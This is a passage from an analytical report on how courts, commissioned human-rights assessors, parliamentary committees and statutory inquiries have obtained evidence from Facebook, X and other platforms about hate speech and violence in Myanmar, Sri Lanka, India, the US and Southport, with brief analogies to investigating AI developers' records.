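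The Court also found that Myanmar had violated its binding order of January 2020 to prevent the destruction of evidence. Facebook was under no such order in August 2018, yet it kept records that were still usable years later. If it had erased the pages when it removed them, neither section 1782 nor the Mechanism's patience could have recovered them. A developer could likewise delete an AI agent's transcripts before an investigator asks for them.

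Although the copies were safe, access was slow. More than five and a half years passed between the removal of the 43 pages and the publication of the analysis. The delay did little harm to a court case about past events, but it was far too long for anyone hoping to change how Facebook moderated posts in Myanmar, particularly after the army seized power in February 2021.

The judges rejected Gambia's separate claim of direct and public incitement to genocide by fourteen votes to one. According to Solomon, they accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but were not satisfied that the authors had intended to destroy the Rohingya or had made "a direct appeal for the commission of genocide". Private messages among the campaign's planners might have shown their intent, but Boasberg had refused to release such records, and it is not known whether any exist.

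The Court had no jurisdiction over Meta, and Solomon complains that the judgment leaves the company's responsibility largely unaddressed. The gap extends beyond the judgment, because both efforts to obtain Facebook's records concentrated on the military. Gambia was suing Myanmar and wanted proof of what the state had done. The Mechanism was collecting evidence of crimes, and its study concerned the army's part in spreading hate speech. Neither effort was meant to fill the gaps that the 2018 mission had left on reach, ranking and what managers knew. The judges' finding about an "atmosphere" goes little further on Facebook's own contribution than the mission's finding about a "climate".

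## Assessments that the company commissioned

In May 2018, while the UN mission on Myanmar was still at work, Facebook hired consultants to study how its products affected human rights there, and let them question its staff. This kind of study is called a human-rights impact assessment, and the company being assessed usually commissions and pays for it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, commissioned at least six more.

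### How an assessment works

The method for these assessments comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should find out whom their business harms, act on what they learn and explain publicly what they did. The principles are not legally binding, but Facebook had also committed to such assessments by joining the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups.

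BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), the Myanmar study, sets out the steps of such an assessment. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) is a nonprofit consultancy with more than 250 member companies. Assessors start with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main treaties, so that they don't rule anything out in advance. They then study the company's products and the country, interview people whose rights may be at risk, and narrow the list. In Myanmar, they dropped land and labour rights and ranked security first.

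Assessors then rank the remaining harms by severity. They ask how many people a harm could affect, how serious it would be for each victim, and whether any remedy could restore the victim's earlier position. They also estimate how likely the harm is, in BSR's case over the next five years, and the company's leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of whoever does the harm.

Last, the assessors judge the company's own part in the harm. The company may have caused the harm or contributed to harm that others did, or it may only be linked to the harm through its products, services or business relationships. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should stop doing so and help to repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should still use its leverage, but it does not have to provide a remedy itself. The assessors' choice of category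 therefore mattered a good deal to the Rohingya.

### BSR's study of Myanmar

Facebook paid for the study, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, local nonprofits, start-ups, foreign investors and government representatives, and kept their names confidential. They also interviewed Facebook employees, but BSR does not say how many or in which jobs. Every quotation in the report comes from someone outside the company.

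BSR read Facebook's policies and other documents, but wrote that it had not completely examined the company's data and records. It said its conclusions were valid only if the information it received was accurate and complete. It described the study as neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission, and judging whether the policies worked was outside its scope. The report contains no reach figures, complaint logs or internal messages. Its numbers on moderation, such as the 60 Myanmar-language reviewers employed in August 2018, come from Facebook's public announcements. Facebook commented on the draft before BSR finished it.

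The report says Facebook greatly widened free expression in a country that had had almost none. It also calls Facebook "a useful platform" for people who wanted to incite violence, but notes that nobody fully understood how posts and offline harm were related. Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate and wanted the company to enforce them. Some local groups felt that Facebook had left enforcement to them. Civil society organisations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012.

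BSR concluded that Facebook did not cause or contribute to the security risks, which included hate speech and incitement, but was "directly linked" to them through its users' actions. It found that Facebook did contribute to violations of free expression when it removed legitimate posts by mistake. Under this classification, Facebook contributes to harm by deleting a harmless post but not by leaving up a call for murder that users have reported. That is hard to defend, since the company makes the decision in both cases. BSR seems to have moved away from this view. In its 2022 study of Israel and Palestine, it stated that it counted a company's omissions as actions, citing the Guiding Principles.

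Another consultancy, Article One, reached a different conclusion about Sri Lanka in the same year. In March 2018, mobs there attacked Muslims and burned their mosques, shops and homes after false rumours that a Muslim restaurant owner put sterilisation pills in his food. *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) uses four tests based on UN guidance: whether the company gave people an incentive to do harm, made the harm easier, failed to examine the risks properly, and knew or should have known about them. Article One found that the platform had "contributed to spreading rumors and hate speech", which may have led to violence. Activists in Myanmar had also warned Facebook and received little response, so the same tests would probably have led to a similar finding there.

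### The dispute over the Myanmar report

Facebook published the full report on 5 November 2018. In an accompanying post, it said BSR had concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence, and it said it agreed. BSR's own text is milder, saying that many of the people consulted, and Facebook itself, "emphasized that previous Facebook efforts have fallen short".

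Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a critique on an international law blog, called the report "anodyne" and noted the same gap between its contents and the news coverage, which treated it as a confession. The critique objected that BSR had set out to "identify and prioritize" harms, where the Guiding Principles say "identify and assess", and so avoided assessing harm already done. BSR did assess how severe each harm was, so the wording matters less than the critique suggests. But the complaint about the past is fair, because BSR stated that its tables and recommendations were "focused on the future, rather than the past", and it did not work through the UN mission's criticisms of Facebook.

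The critique also attacked BSR's remark that Facebook's link to the violations "should not be overestimated", because a state's duty to protect its people does not excuse a company. But it wrongly claimed that BSR had ignored the "directly linked" category, which BSR used for most of the harms it listed. The better criticism is that BSR used the category too readily.

BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* defends the consultancy's decision to focus on how to protect people in future, since the UN mission had already documented what happened. This reasoning is reasonable for events in the villages and posts on public pages, but much less convincing for events inside Facebook, which the mission had been unable to investigate. BSR was talking to the employees who could have explained how the company had handled years of warnings, but its report doesn't cover this.

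BSR also praised Facebook for publishing the report without redactions. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) makes the same point and explains that publication went beyond what the alliance requires. The alliance's members have to show the people they consulted that senior managers have considered the findings, but they do not have to publish the findings in full. The alliance supported the publication but took no position on the findings.

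The defenders also argue that Facebook acted on the advice. By November 2018 it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar languages, one short of its target for the year. BSR had recommended a stand-alone human rights policy and regular public reports, and Meta had both by 2022. It made less progress on disclosure. BSR had asked for a Myanmar edition of the company's enforcement report, showing how common hate speech was and how fast moderators responded. Facebook agreed that more data would be valuable and released a few figures, including that it had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in the third quarter of 2018 before users reported it. It released no estimate of how much it had missed. BSR also advised Facebook to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, a question the UN mission had wanted independent outsiders to examine.

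### What Meta published about other countries

Facebook released three more assessments together in May 2020. *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia* (Sissons and Warofka, 2020), written by the company's own human rights staff, reported that Facebook had funded all three and that the assessors had kept editorial control. Two more disclosures, on India and on Israel and Palestine, followed in 2022.

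| Country | Assessor and research | Consulted outside the company | Published | Response to recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Article One, August–September 2018 | 29 organisations and experts, plus 150 users in focus groups that Facebook led | Executive summary, May 2020 | Lists of measures taken and in progress; two proposals set aside |
| Indonesia | Article One, December 2018 | 35 organisations and experts | Executive summary, May 2020 | Similar lists; the same two proposals set aside |
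| Cambodia | BSR, mainly October and December 2018 | About 35 people | Executive summary, May 2020 | Some measures taken, such as hiring Khmer-speaking reviewers |
| India | Foley Hoag, commissioned in late 2019 | 40 activists, academics and journalists | Meta's own four-page summary, July 2022 | Recommendations not disclosed |
| Israel and Palestine | BSR, September 2021–April 2022 | Interviews in the region and elsewhere | BSR's findings, September 2022 | Of 21, 10 accepted, 4 accepted in part, 6 under assessment, 1 refused |

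The research was 20 months old when the Sri Lanka summary appeared. In its response, *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), Facebook attributed the delay to further unrest and the work of fixing the problems. Local groups told Article One that they had been contacting Facebook about misuse since 2009, and that the company largely ignored them until the government shut down social media in March 2018. Article One also said that ranking software designed to increase engagement, regardless of a post's truth or purpose, had "potentially exacerbated" the harm. It said Facebook had since phased out this software, but the summary gives no data on its effects.

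Facebook apologised publicly, as Article One had suggested. According to a press report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sri Lanka* (2020), the company said it recognised and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted".

It is harder to tell which other changes the assessment caused. Facebook's list of changes resulting from the study "and related processes" includes publishing its internal moderation guidelines, which it had done in April 2018, four months before Article One's first visit. The list in Facebook's *Indonesia Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020) is much the same, because many of the measures were global. In both responses, Facebook doubted that anyone could build an AI system to predict when online hate would lead to violence, and said it was unlikely to invite open public comment on its rules. It did not answer some awkward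 proposals, such as letting users switch off Facebook's selection of what they saw, or publishing the number of moderators for each language.

Article One's *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of Facebook’s Platforms in Indonesia* (2018) dealt mainly with political hoaxes and with prosecutions for blasphemy and defamation. It again found Facebook's response slow and at times insufficient. The research ended before the April 2019 election, so readers in 2020 could not learn from it how the company had handled the vote.

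In Cambodia, much of the danger came from the state, which arrested people for what they posted, liked or shared. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2019) recommended that Facebook decide when it would speak out about such arrests and consider banning political advertising in countries without free and fair elections. Facebook began encouraging users to secure their accounts with authenticator apps instead of text messages. The published summary of the longer report omits any judgement on whether Facebook caused, contributed to or was linked to the harms, which is the judgement that had caused the argument over Myanmar.

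Meta disclosed least about India. By January 2022 it had published nothing from the assessment, and rights groups wrote to the company to complain. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that civil society groups feared Facebook was narrowing the study by raising technical objections and demanding more data. In July Meta included its own summary in its first annual human rights report. The summary acknowledged "salient human rights risks", including the advocacy of hatred, as Dawn reported, but left out Foley Hoag's recommendations. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) reports that the company did not plan to publish more.

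Ritumbra Manuvie, an academic whom Foley Hoag had interviewed, told Time that the summary was a "cover up". Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that Meta was failing its duty under the Guiding Principles to give enough information for outsiders to judge its response. Access Now appears to be right, since outsiders cannot judge a company's response to recommendations they have not seen.

### Inside the moderation system: Israel and Palestine

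In September 2021 the Oversight Board, a panel outside Meta's management that the company created to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent study of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. The resulting study had the best access of the commissioned assessments, but it covered only the crisis of May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas.

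This time BSR examined internal data on moderation in both languages, along with individual cases in which Meta had removed posts or restricted accounts. After adjusting for the number of users, it found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so incitement in Hebrew was more likely to stay up. People also told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used Meta's WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis.

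BSR found that an outsourced worker had mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, then disappeared from search results. Palestinians could see that the hashtag had stopped working, but only someone with inside access could have found out why.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, political participation and protection from discrimination, but it called the bias unintentional. Meta's human rights director, Sissons (2022), emphasised in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* that BSR had found no evidence of intentional bias among staff. Human Rights Watch (2022) supported much of the work but disputed the distinction between intentional and unintentional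 bias, noting that the Palestinian group 7amleh had documented some of the problems for years. This is a good objection because, even if staff never meant to treat Palestinians unfairly, years of complaints had given the company reason to expect the result.

Sissons reported that Meta had since launched a Hebrew classifier and made expert teams responsible for approving blocked keywords. According to Lawfare, the one recommendation Meta refused was to fund public research on how platforms should reconcile their policies with counterterrorism law. The six recommendations "under assessment" are harder to track, because a company can leave a proposal in that category without ever refusing it. In response to Article One's earlier study of the Philippines, Meta had put nine recommendations in that category, accepted 24 and accepted seven in part.

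In December 2021 the Board also called for an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and rumours that raised the risk of violence in Ethiopia. Such recommendations do not bind Meta, so the Board could not commission the study or set its terms.

### What paid access buys and what it costs

Assessors hired by a company can get information that a UN mission has no way to demand. BSR's staff entered Myanmar, which had refused entry to the UN mission, and by 2022 they were reading individual moderation files. A company is also more likely to act on advice it asked for, especially about hiring or software.

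In return, the company decides how much the public sees. Assessors with editorial control decide the wording of their report, but they don't have the right to publish it. Even in the 2022 study, BSR wrote that the moderation data did not meet the quality requirements for detailed external disclosure. Readers therefore have to trust its comparison of Arabic and Hebrew moderation, whereas anyone could have checked the public posts that the UN mission quoted. AI companies that invite outside investigators can set similar limits.

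Assessors may also want to be hired again. BSR studied Myanmar, Cambodia, and Israel and Palestine for Facebook, and reviewed the plans for the Oversight Board. There is no sign that repeat work softened its findings over time, since its 2022 study of Israel and Palestine was harsher than the one on Myanmar. But its reports are mainly advice to a client on what to do next. None of the published assessments of Myanmar, Sri Lanka or Indonesia estimates how much violence Facebook added, although the assessors were in a better position than most outsiders to ask the company for the figures.

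## Parliamentary inquiries

The consultants Facebook hired could question its staff, but the company decided how much of their work to publish. A parliamentary committee decides for itself what to publish, and it can order people in its own country to hand over documents and answer questions. Since 2017, committees in Britain, India and the United States have used these powers on the large platforms, with uneven results.

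### A committee's powers

A committee of elected members usually starts by inviting written evidence, which anyone may send. Its members then question a selection of witnesses in public. Most witnesses come because the committee asked them to, and most documents arrive in answer to a letter. (The letters that legislators have sent to AI companies are requests of this kind.)

If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a summons (a subpoena in the US). Ignoring a summons is contempt, but committees seldom punish contempt themselves. In Delhi, the committee has to recommend action to the full Assembly, which may consult a separate privileges committee before deciding, as the Supreme Court of India explained in *Ajit Mohan & Ors. versus Legislative Assembly* (2021).

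Penalties for refusing to testify vary widely between countries. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign before the Brexit referendum, refused to testify to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee and then ignored an order from the whole House. *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the final report of the committee's inquiry, describes both incidents. The House later admonished him, and he suffered no other penalty. In the United States contempt of Congress is a crime, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, served four months in prison for it.

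These powers are weaker against people and companies abroad. A British committee cannot enforce a summons against someone in California, so an executive who stays there risks little more than bad publicity. The employees a committee can reach often work for a local subsidiary, while the parent company abroad runs the service and holds its records. In 2020, for example, Facebook wrote to the Delhi Assembly that Facebook, Inc., the American parent, operated the platform and provided it to users in India.

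### The Commons and Facebook's internal emails

The Commons committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, began its inquiry into false news and elections in September 2017. The inquiry came to focus on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through a quiz app. Although it did not deal with mass violence, it is relevant here because the MPs obtained a platform's internal emails without the platform's consent. Over about 18 months, they held 23 hearings, questioned 73 witnesses and received more than 170 written submissions.

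Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused three times to give evidence. In November 2018 the committee tried to increase the political pressure on him by inviting members of eight other parliaments to join a seven-hour hearing. Zuckerberg did not attend, and Richard Allan, a Facebook executive, answered instead. Allan admitted that Zuckerberg and other senior managers had known that app developers could still get data that Facebook had publicly said it was restricting. The committee agreed with those who would call this deceit.

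By then the MPs also had internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. They came from a lawsuit that Six4Three, an American app developer, had brought against Facebook over its loss of access to data about users' friends. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business that November, the committee ordered him to hand over the documents. He complied rather than risk being in contempt of Parliament. The committee published 250 pages on 5 December and more the following February.

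The emails showed how Facebook had used its users' data as a bargaining tool. After it announced that apps would lose access to data about users' friends, it let selected companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep that access. According to a November 2013 discussion, 5,200 apps had such special permissions. Two months earlier, an employee had proposed telling developers that they must spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertising to keep their access to data. In January 2013 a manager suggested cutting off Vine, a new video app from Twitter, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

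Zuckerberg responded on his Facebook page within four hours, writing that the emails were only part of the discussions and that the company had changed its rules to stop abusive apps. The papers came from an opponent's lawsuit, and the committee published a selection of them. But Zuckerberg did not deny that they were genuine, and the exchange about Vine is hard to explain as protection against abusive apps. The committee identified data, advertising and competition as the main subjects, so the papers are of little help in studying how Facebook handled incitement.

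The government replied in May 2019, according to the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*. MPs had already created a permanent sub-committee to continue the work, as Collins told the Commons in Hansard's *Sub-Committee on Disinformation* (2019). The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on social media, followed only in October 2023. The minister responsible had told the committee that its report would help him draft the government's plans for that law, but those plans were under way before the inquiry ended, so it is hard to say how much the MPs influenced them.

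In 2021 the Supreme Court of India cited the inquiry when it rejected Facebook's description of itself as merely a platform for other people's posts.

### Facebook and the Delhi riots

That case arose from riots between Hindus and Muslims in north-east Delhi from 24 to 29 February 2020, which killed 53 people. The riots followed protests over a new citizenship law, and Deccan Herald reported that viral posts, mainly on Facebook, had "added fuel to the fire". On 2 March the Delhi Assembly created a nine-member Committee on Peace and Harmony. Its chairman, Raghav Chadha, belonged to the Aam Aadmi Party, which governed Delhi. The rival BJP governed India and controlled Delhi's police.

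The committee's terms of reference covered whatever might disturb harmony between communities, and required it to recommend action against anyone incriminated by the evidence it found. It received thousands of complaints, some of which alleged that Facebook had failed to act on hate speech. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had favoured the ruling party and Hindu hardliners, and the committee began hearing witnesses about Facebook.

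On 31 August, before anyone from Facebook had testified, Chadha told a press conference that the company seemed to have colluded with "vested interests" in the riots. He wanted the police to investigate it as a co-accused. The committee then summoned Ajit Mohan, the head of Facebook India. When the company objected, the committee summoned Mohan again and warned him that failure to appear would count as a breach of its privilege. He and the company went to the Supreme Court.

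Facebook's lawyers argued that a legislature's privileges exist to protect its own work, so it cannot use them to force outsiders to testify. They also claimed a right to silence, and argued that only the central government could regulate platforms and keep order in Delhi. Mohan had already appeared before a committee of the national parliament. The judges inferred from this that Facebook attended when it suited its business, and called that position "completely unacceptable".

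In July 2021, after 26 hours of argument, the judges dismissed the petition. They held that committees could not do their work without the power to compel attendance, and that this power applied to outsiders as well as members. But because the Assembly cannot make laws on police or public order, the committee had to drop its plan to recommend action against suspects, and Facebook's representative could refuse to answer questions directly about those two subjects. The judges wrote that Chadha's statements were "completely outside the remit of the Committee". They added that without those statements and the invalid term of reference, they might have made Facebook pay heavy costs for coming to court so early.

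These limits make it difficult to question a company about a riot. The committee could presumably ask how many moderators read Hindi, but Facebook could probably decline to say which accounts had organised a particular attack or what it had told the police about them. The committee could still learn how the company worked in general, though the judges largely barred it from examining how the company's failures were connected to the killings.

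Facebook India asked for 14 more days to prepare and appeared on 18 November 2021. The committee had by then addressed its summons to the company, which sent its public policy director, Shivnath Thukral, and a colleague in place of Mohan. Chadha asked for users' complaints from a month before the riots to two months after them, according to Rediff's *Delhi riots* (2021). This was a sensible request because the complaints would have shown what warnings the company had and when. The committee also asked Thukral about the religion of the policy team and the board. Facebook replied that it could not share data on the inflammatory posts it had removed, according to The Quint's *Can't Share Data on Inflammatory Posts Removed During Delhi Riots*. Almost 21 months after the riots, the committee had established its right to question the company but had not received the records.

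### The 6 January committee's unpublished memo

The US House of Representatives had a great advantage over the British and Indian committees, because most of the platforms it wanted to question were American. After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while Congress was confirming his election defeat, the House set up a select committee and told it to examine how online platforms might have contributed to the attack (Hendrix, 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*).

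The committee first asked more than a dozen platforms for documents. It found the replies inadequate and subpoenaed Alphabet (the owner of Google and YouTube), Meta, Reddit and Twitter in January 2022, according to PBS's *Twitter, Meta among social media giants subpoenaed by Jan. 6 panel* (2022). In *The hot air behind Congress’ social media subpoenas*, Carpenter (2022) accepted that the committee had valid grounds but suspected political theatre.

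A group of the investigation's staff, known as the Purple Team, spent over a year investigating the platforms. They went through tens of thousands of company documents, analysed thousands of posts and interviewed executives and former employees. Most of what is known about their unpublished findings comes from a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023).

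Witnesses at these inquiries could describe who inside a company had given warnings and what happened to those warnings, which the UN mission on Myanmar had been unable to learn about Facebook. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former member of Twitter's safety policy team, testified that by 19 December 2020 staff were warning that talk of civil unrest had centred on 6 January. Ten days later they warned that the company had no coordinated plan. On the day of the attack, Navaroli was pasting a hashtag that called for Vice President Mike Pence's execution into Twitter's public search box and flagging the tweets one by one. Former employees also testified that Trump's account was the only one ordinary moderators could not open in one of their main tools.

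The investigators had thought platforms might have tolerated dangerous posts to protect their profits, but *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, a Just Security article by former members of the team, reports that they found little direct evidence of this. Managers had more often resisted tougher rules because they feared angering the political right. At Twitter, for example, the safety chief Del Harvey blocked a draft policy on coded threats, arguing that a phrase such as "locked and loaded" might refer to self-defence.

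The former investigators also concluded that Facebook's recommendation software had not caused the growth of the "Stop the Steal" groups, which spread false claims that Trump had won. A small number of organisers had invited huge numbers of people. This finding covers one movement on one platform, but it is a reason not to assume that ranking software is responsible whenever extreme material spreads fast. The team needed inside information to reach it, including leaked Facebook documents. They had much less information about YouTube, and suspected that the company might not keep the data needed to study the effect of its recommendations.

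The committee learned little about how much the platforms had contributed to the violence. Brian Fishman, who had led Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told it that the company should have acted more aggressively against Stop the Steal, but that this would not have prevented the attack. His criticism of his former employer makes him more believable on the second point, though it was only his judgement. The former investigators responded to such doubts by arguing that platforms must guard against abuse whether or not they directly cause violence. That is a reasonable standard for judging a company's conduct, but it does not settle how much the platforms contributed.

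The team set out its findings in a 122-page memo covering about 15 platforms. The committee's 845-page final report dealt almost entirely with Trump, and its main recommendation on social media was for congressional committees to "continue to evaluate" the companies' policies. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that committee leaders did not want to examine extremism in the Republican Party beyond Trump, or to fight powerful technology companies in public. Two of them also said that Liz Cheney, the Republican vice-chair, never signed further subpoenas that staff had drafted, including one for Harvey, who did not testify.

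Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, denied that she had opposed including more detail on the companies. She said she had edited the text so that it cited the committee's evidence instead of news articles, and that the chairman had decided to spread the social media findings across other parts of the report. Her account may be true, and the anonymous sources may have resented the cuts. But it doesn't explain why the committee left out a long memo based largely on its own evidence, or why the subpoenas went unsigned.

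The public could still read much of the evidence, because the committee released hundreds of pages of interview transcripts. The Post then published the leaked draft in January 2023.

### The Southport killings and the 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024 a knife attacker killed three girls at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in north-west England (Full Fact, *An Urgent Call for Action*, 2025). Within hours, posts falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what they could reveal about the 17-year-old suspect. Riots broke out across the country over the following week, and many rioters attacked mosques and migrants. A Commons committee examined social media's role in the riots, while the killings became the subject of a separate public inquiry.

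The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its findings in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The committee held four public hearings and a private roundtable, received more than 80 written submissions and had an expert briefing on algorithms. Google, Meta, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) gave evidence.

Much of the evidence on reach came from outside researchers. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation, estimated that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so the number of people who saw the claims was smaller. The committee also reported that the false name had been seen 420,000 times, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people. Potential reach is the total number of followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared.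 It is some 4,000 times the number of views, which suggests that it is a very poor measure of how many people saw the name.

The best evidence on recommendation software was narrower. The false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches, so outsiders could see each platform's software showing it to people who might never have looked for it. TikTok told the MPs that it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day. Nobody outside the companies could similarly check the feeds where users see most posts.

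The committee asked the companies for high-level descriptions of their recommendation algorithms. Meta supplied some written detail. TikTok sent an infographic and said that fuller disclosure would reveal commercial secrets and help people evade its protections. X had published part of its code in 2023. The MPs concluded that none of this gave them a detailed and current picture. X also refused to say whether advertisers had paused their spending during the riots, calling this sensitive business information.

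Even so, the committee wrote that it had "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including the amplification of harmful posts by recommendation algorithms, had played a key part in driving the violence. It also acknowledged that secrecy and the difficulty of proving causes made the true extent of amplification hard to assess. There is strong evidence that online activity in general contributed, since people used social media to spread the false name and organise riots, but much weaker evidence that ranking software made the riots larger. One witness, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, compared X to a carrier pigeon and asked the MPs to look at society as a whole. This comparison understates X's role, because X selects which posts to show each user.

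The MPs recommended a large research project, led by independent researchers with full access to the platforms' recommendation systems. If it found significant harm, companies that failed to act would face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The MPs also wanted software that would reduce the spread of claims fact-checkers had found misleading. They called for clear labels on AI-generated content because people had used generative AI to spread false material during the riots.

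Baroness Jones, the minister for online safety, had argued at the hearings that the Online Safety Act would have made a "material" difference if it had been fully in force, because the regulator, Ofcom, could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. Ofcom's own witness confirmed that the Act was not designed for misinformation that is harmful but legal. The two statements are compatible, but the minister's answer did not address the false name, which the Act would probably not have covered.

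The government and Ofcom answered the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2025, in the committee's *3rd Special Report* (2025). The disagreement continued in 2026, when MPs renewed their calls for reform and the government pushed back, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (May 2026).

### Politicians as investigators

A legislature's greatest advantage is its freedom to publish. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and an Act of 1840 protects papers published by order of Parliament. The Commons could therefore release emails that a Californian court had sealed, while a consultant or journalist who did so would have taken a considerable legal risk. This protection did not cover Kramer in California, where his company was still suing Facebook in the court that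 had sealed the papers. An employee who gave an AI company's internal records to a foreign parliament would face a similar problem.

Cross-examination is valuable when the witness knows the facts and cannot just repeat a prepared statement. Allan's admission about Zuckerberg came from persistent questioning. Former employees were even better witnesses, because they had seen the decisions and no longer worked for the company. The 6 January investigators interviewed several of them and later released the transcripts. In the Southport inquiry, MPs questioned representatives of Meta, TikTok and X together in a single hearing. None of the representatives could say whether the Online Safety Act would have changed their company's response to the riots.

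Commons committees also have few people who could examine a platform's systems. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee listed ten staff in 2019, mostly clerks, assistants and media officers. It hired a consultancy to analyse one set of data and took advice from Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission. This kind of help is enough for reading emails, but testing a ranking system requires engineers with access to it. The science committee therefore proposed that independent researchers do the work.

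Party interest did the most damage in Delhi, where a chairman announced a conclusion before hearing the company, and in Washington, where members left out evidence that was awkward for politicians and companies. But party interest does not always decide an inquiry's outcome. Labour MPs held seven of the 11 seats on the science committee, yet the committee reported that its questions to regulators and the Labour government had met with "confusion and contradiction at high levels".

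## Public inquiries and prosecutors with legal force

The retired judge who led the public inquiry into the Southport killings could order companies to hand over records under threat of prosecution. New Zealand gave similar powers to the commissioners who investigated the 2019 shootings at two Christchurch mosques. New York's attorney general used subpoenas after a racist attack on a Buffalo supermarket in 2022.

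### How a statutory inquiry gets evidence

The Inquiries Act 2005 allows a British minister to set up an inquiry with legal powers, choose its chair and write its terms of reference. The Home Secretary announced the Southport inquiry in April 2025 and appointed Sir Adrian Fulford, a former Court of Appeal judge, to chair it.

The Southport Inquiry's *Witness Statement Protocol* (2025) sets out how Fulford obtains witness statements. He first sends a written request, called a Rule 9 request, with a deadline. The recipient must keep it confidential, even from other possible witnesses, and must answer in a signed statement of truth. If the recipient refuses, answers incompletely or misses the deadline, Fulford can issue a binding notice under section 21 of the Act. The recipient may object that it cannot comply or that the demand is unreasonable, but Fulford himself rules on the objection. Ignoring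 a notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by a fine or imprisonment, and Fulford can ask the High Court to enforce the notice.

A statutory inquiry may not rule on civil or criminal liability, but its chair may state facts from which others will infer liability. In the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), for example, its chair, Fulford, found that Hunting and Knives, an online shop that had sold the attacker a machete, marketed knives irresponsibly. He also found that it had sent 2,811 packages to the United Kingdom, nearly all containing knives or machetes, probably without a single age check on delivery. Because he could not rule on whether this was a crime, he recommended that the Metropolitan Police consider investigating.

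### The attacker's accounts on X and Instagram

The first phase examined how a 17-year-old was able to kill three children when the police, schools and social services had known for years that he was violent. Merseyside Police had already spoken to 547 witnesses and taken 405 statements, and the inquiry obtained 32 more statements about the attack and its aftermath. To spare the surviving children, Fulford had the senior detective describe the attack in public. He also heard from the agencies that had dealt with the attacker and from companies including X, Meta and Amazon.

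Fulford published his findings on 13 April 2026 and put most of the blame on public agencies, none of which had taken responsibility for the danger the boy posed. He identified five fundamental problems, including the failure to oversee the boy's life online.

The evidence about X concerned a single search, which the attacker made at 11:04 on 29 July 2024, six minutes before he left home. He searched for the stabbing of Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel, whom a teenager had attacked during a livestreamed sermon in Sydney that April. When detectives repeated the search, they found the full video. X classed the video as sensitive and hid it from users under 18, but relied on the date of birth users entered.

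The inquiry therefore wanted to know what date of birth he had given. It had served a section 21 notice on X in September 2025 asking for any information about his accounts. X did not confirm that it held a date of birth for one account until the evening of 3 November, the night before its witness was due to testify. It then insisted on a second notice, although the first already covered the information. On 14 November, hours before the new deadline, X gave the date as 1 January 1990, which made him 34. X said it held no date of birth for the account he appears to have used on the morning of the attack, which he had deactivated the same day. Fulford inferred that he had lied there too, as he had on Instagram.

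BBC News reported from the hearing that X had also overlooked three of the attacker's accounts because of a data entry error, according to the inquiry's counsel, Nicholas Moss. An outsider has no good way to detect such an omission because the company runs the search. An investigator who asks an AI developer for every transcript from an incident faces the same problem.

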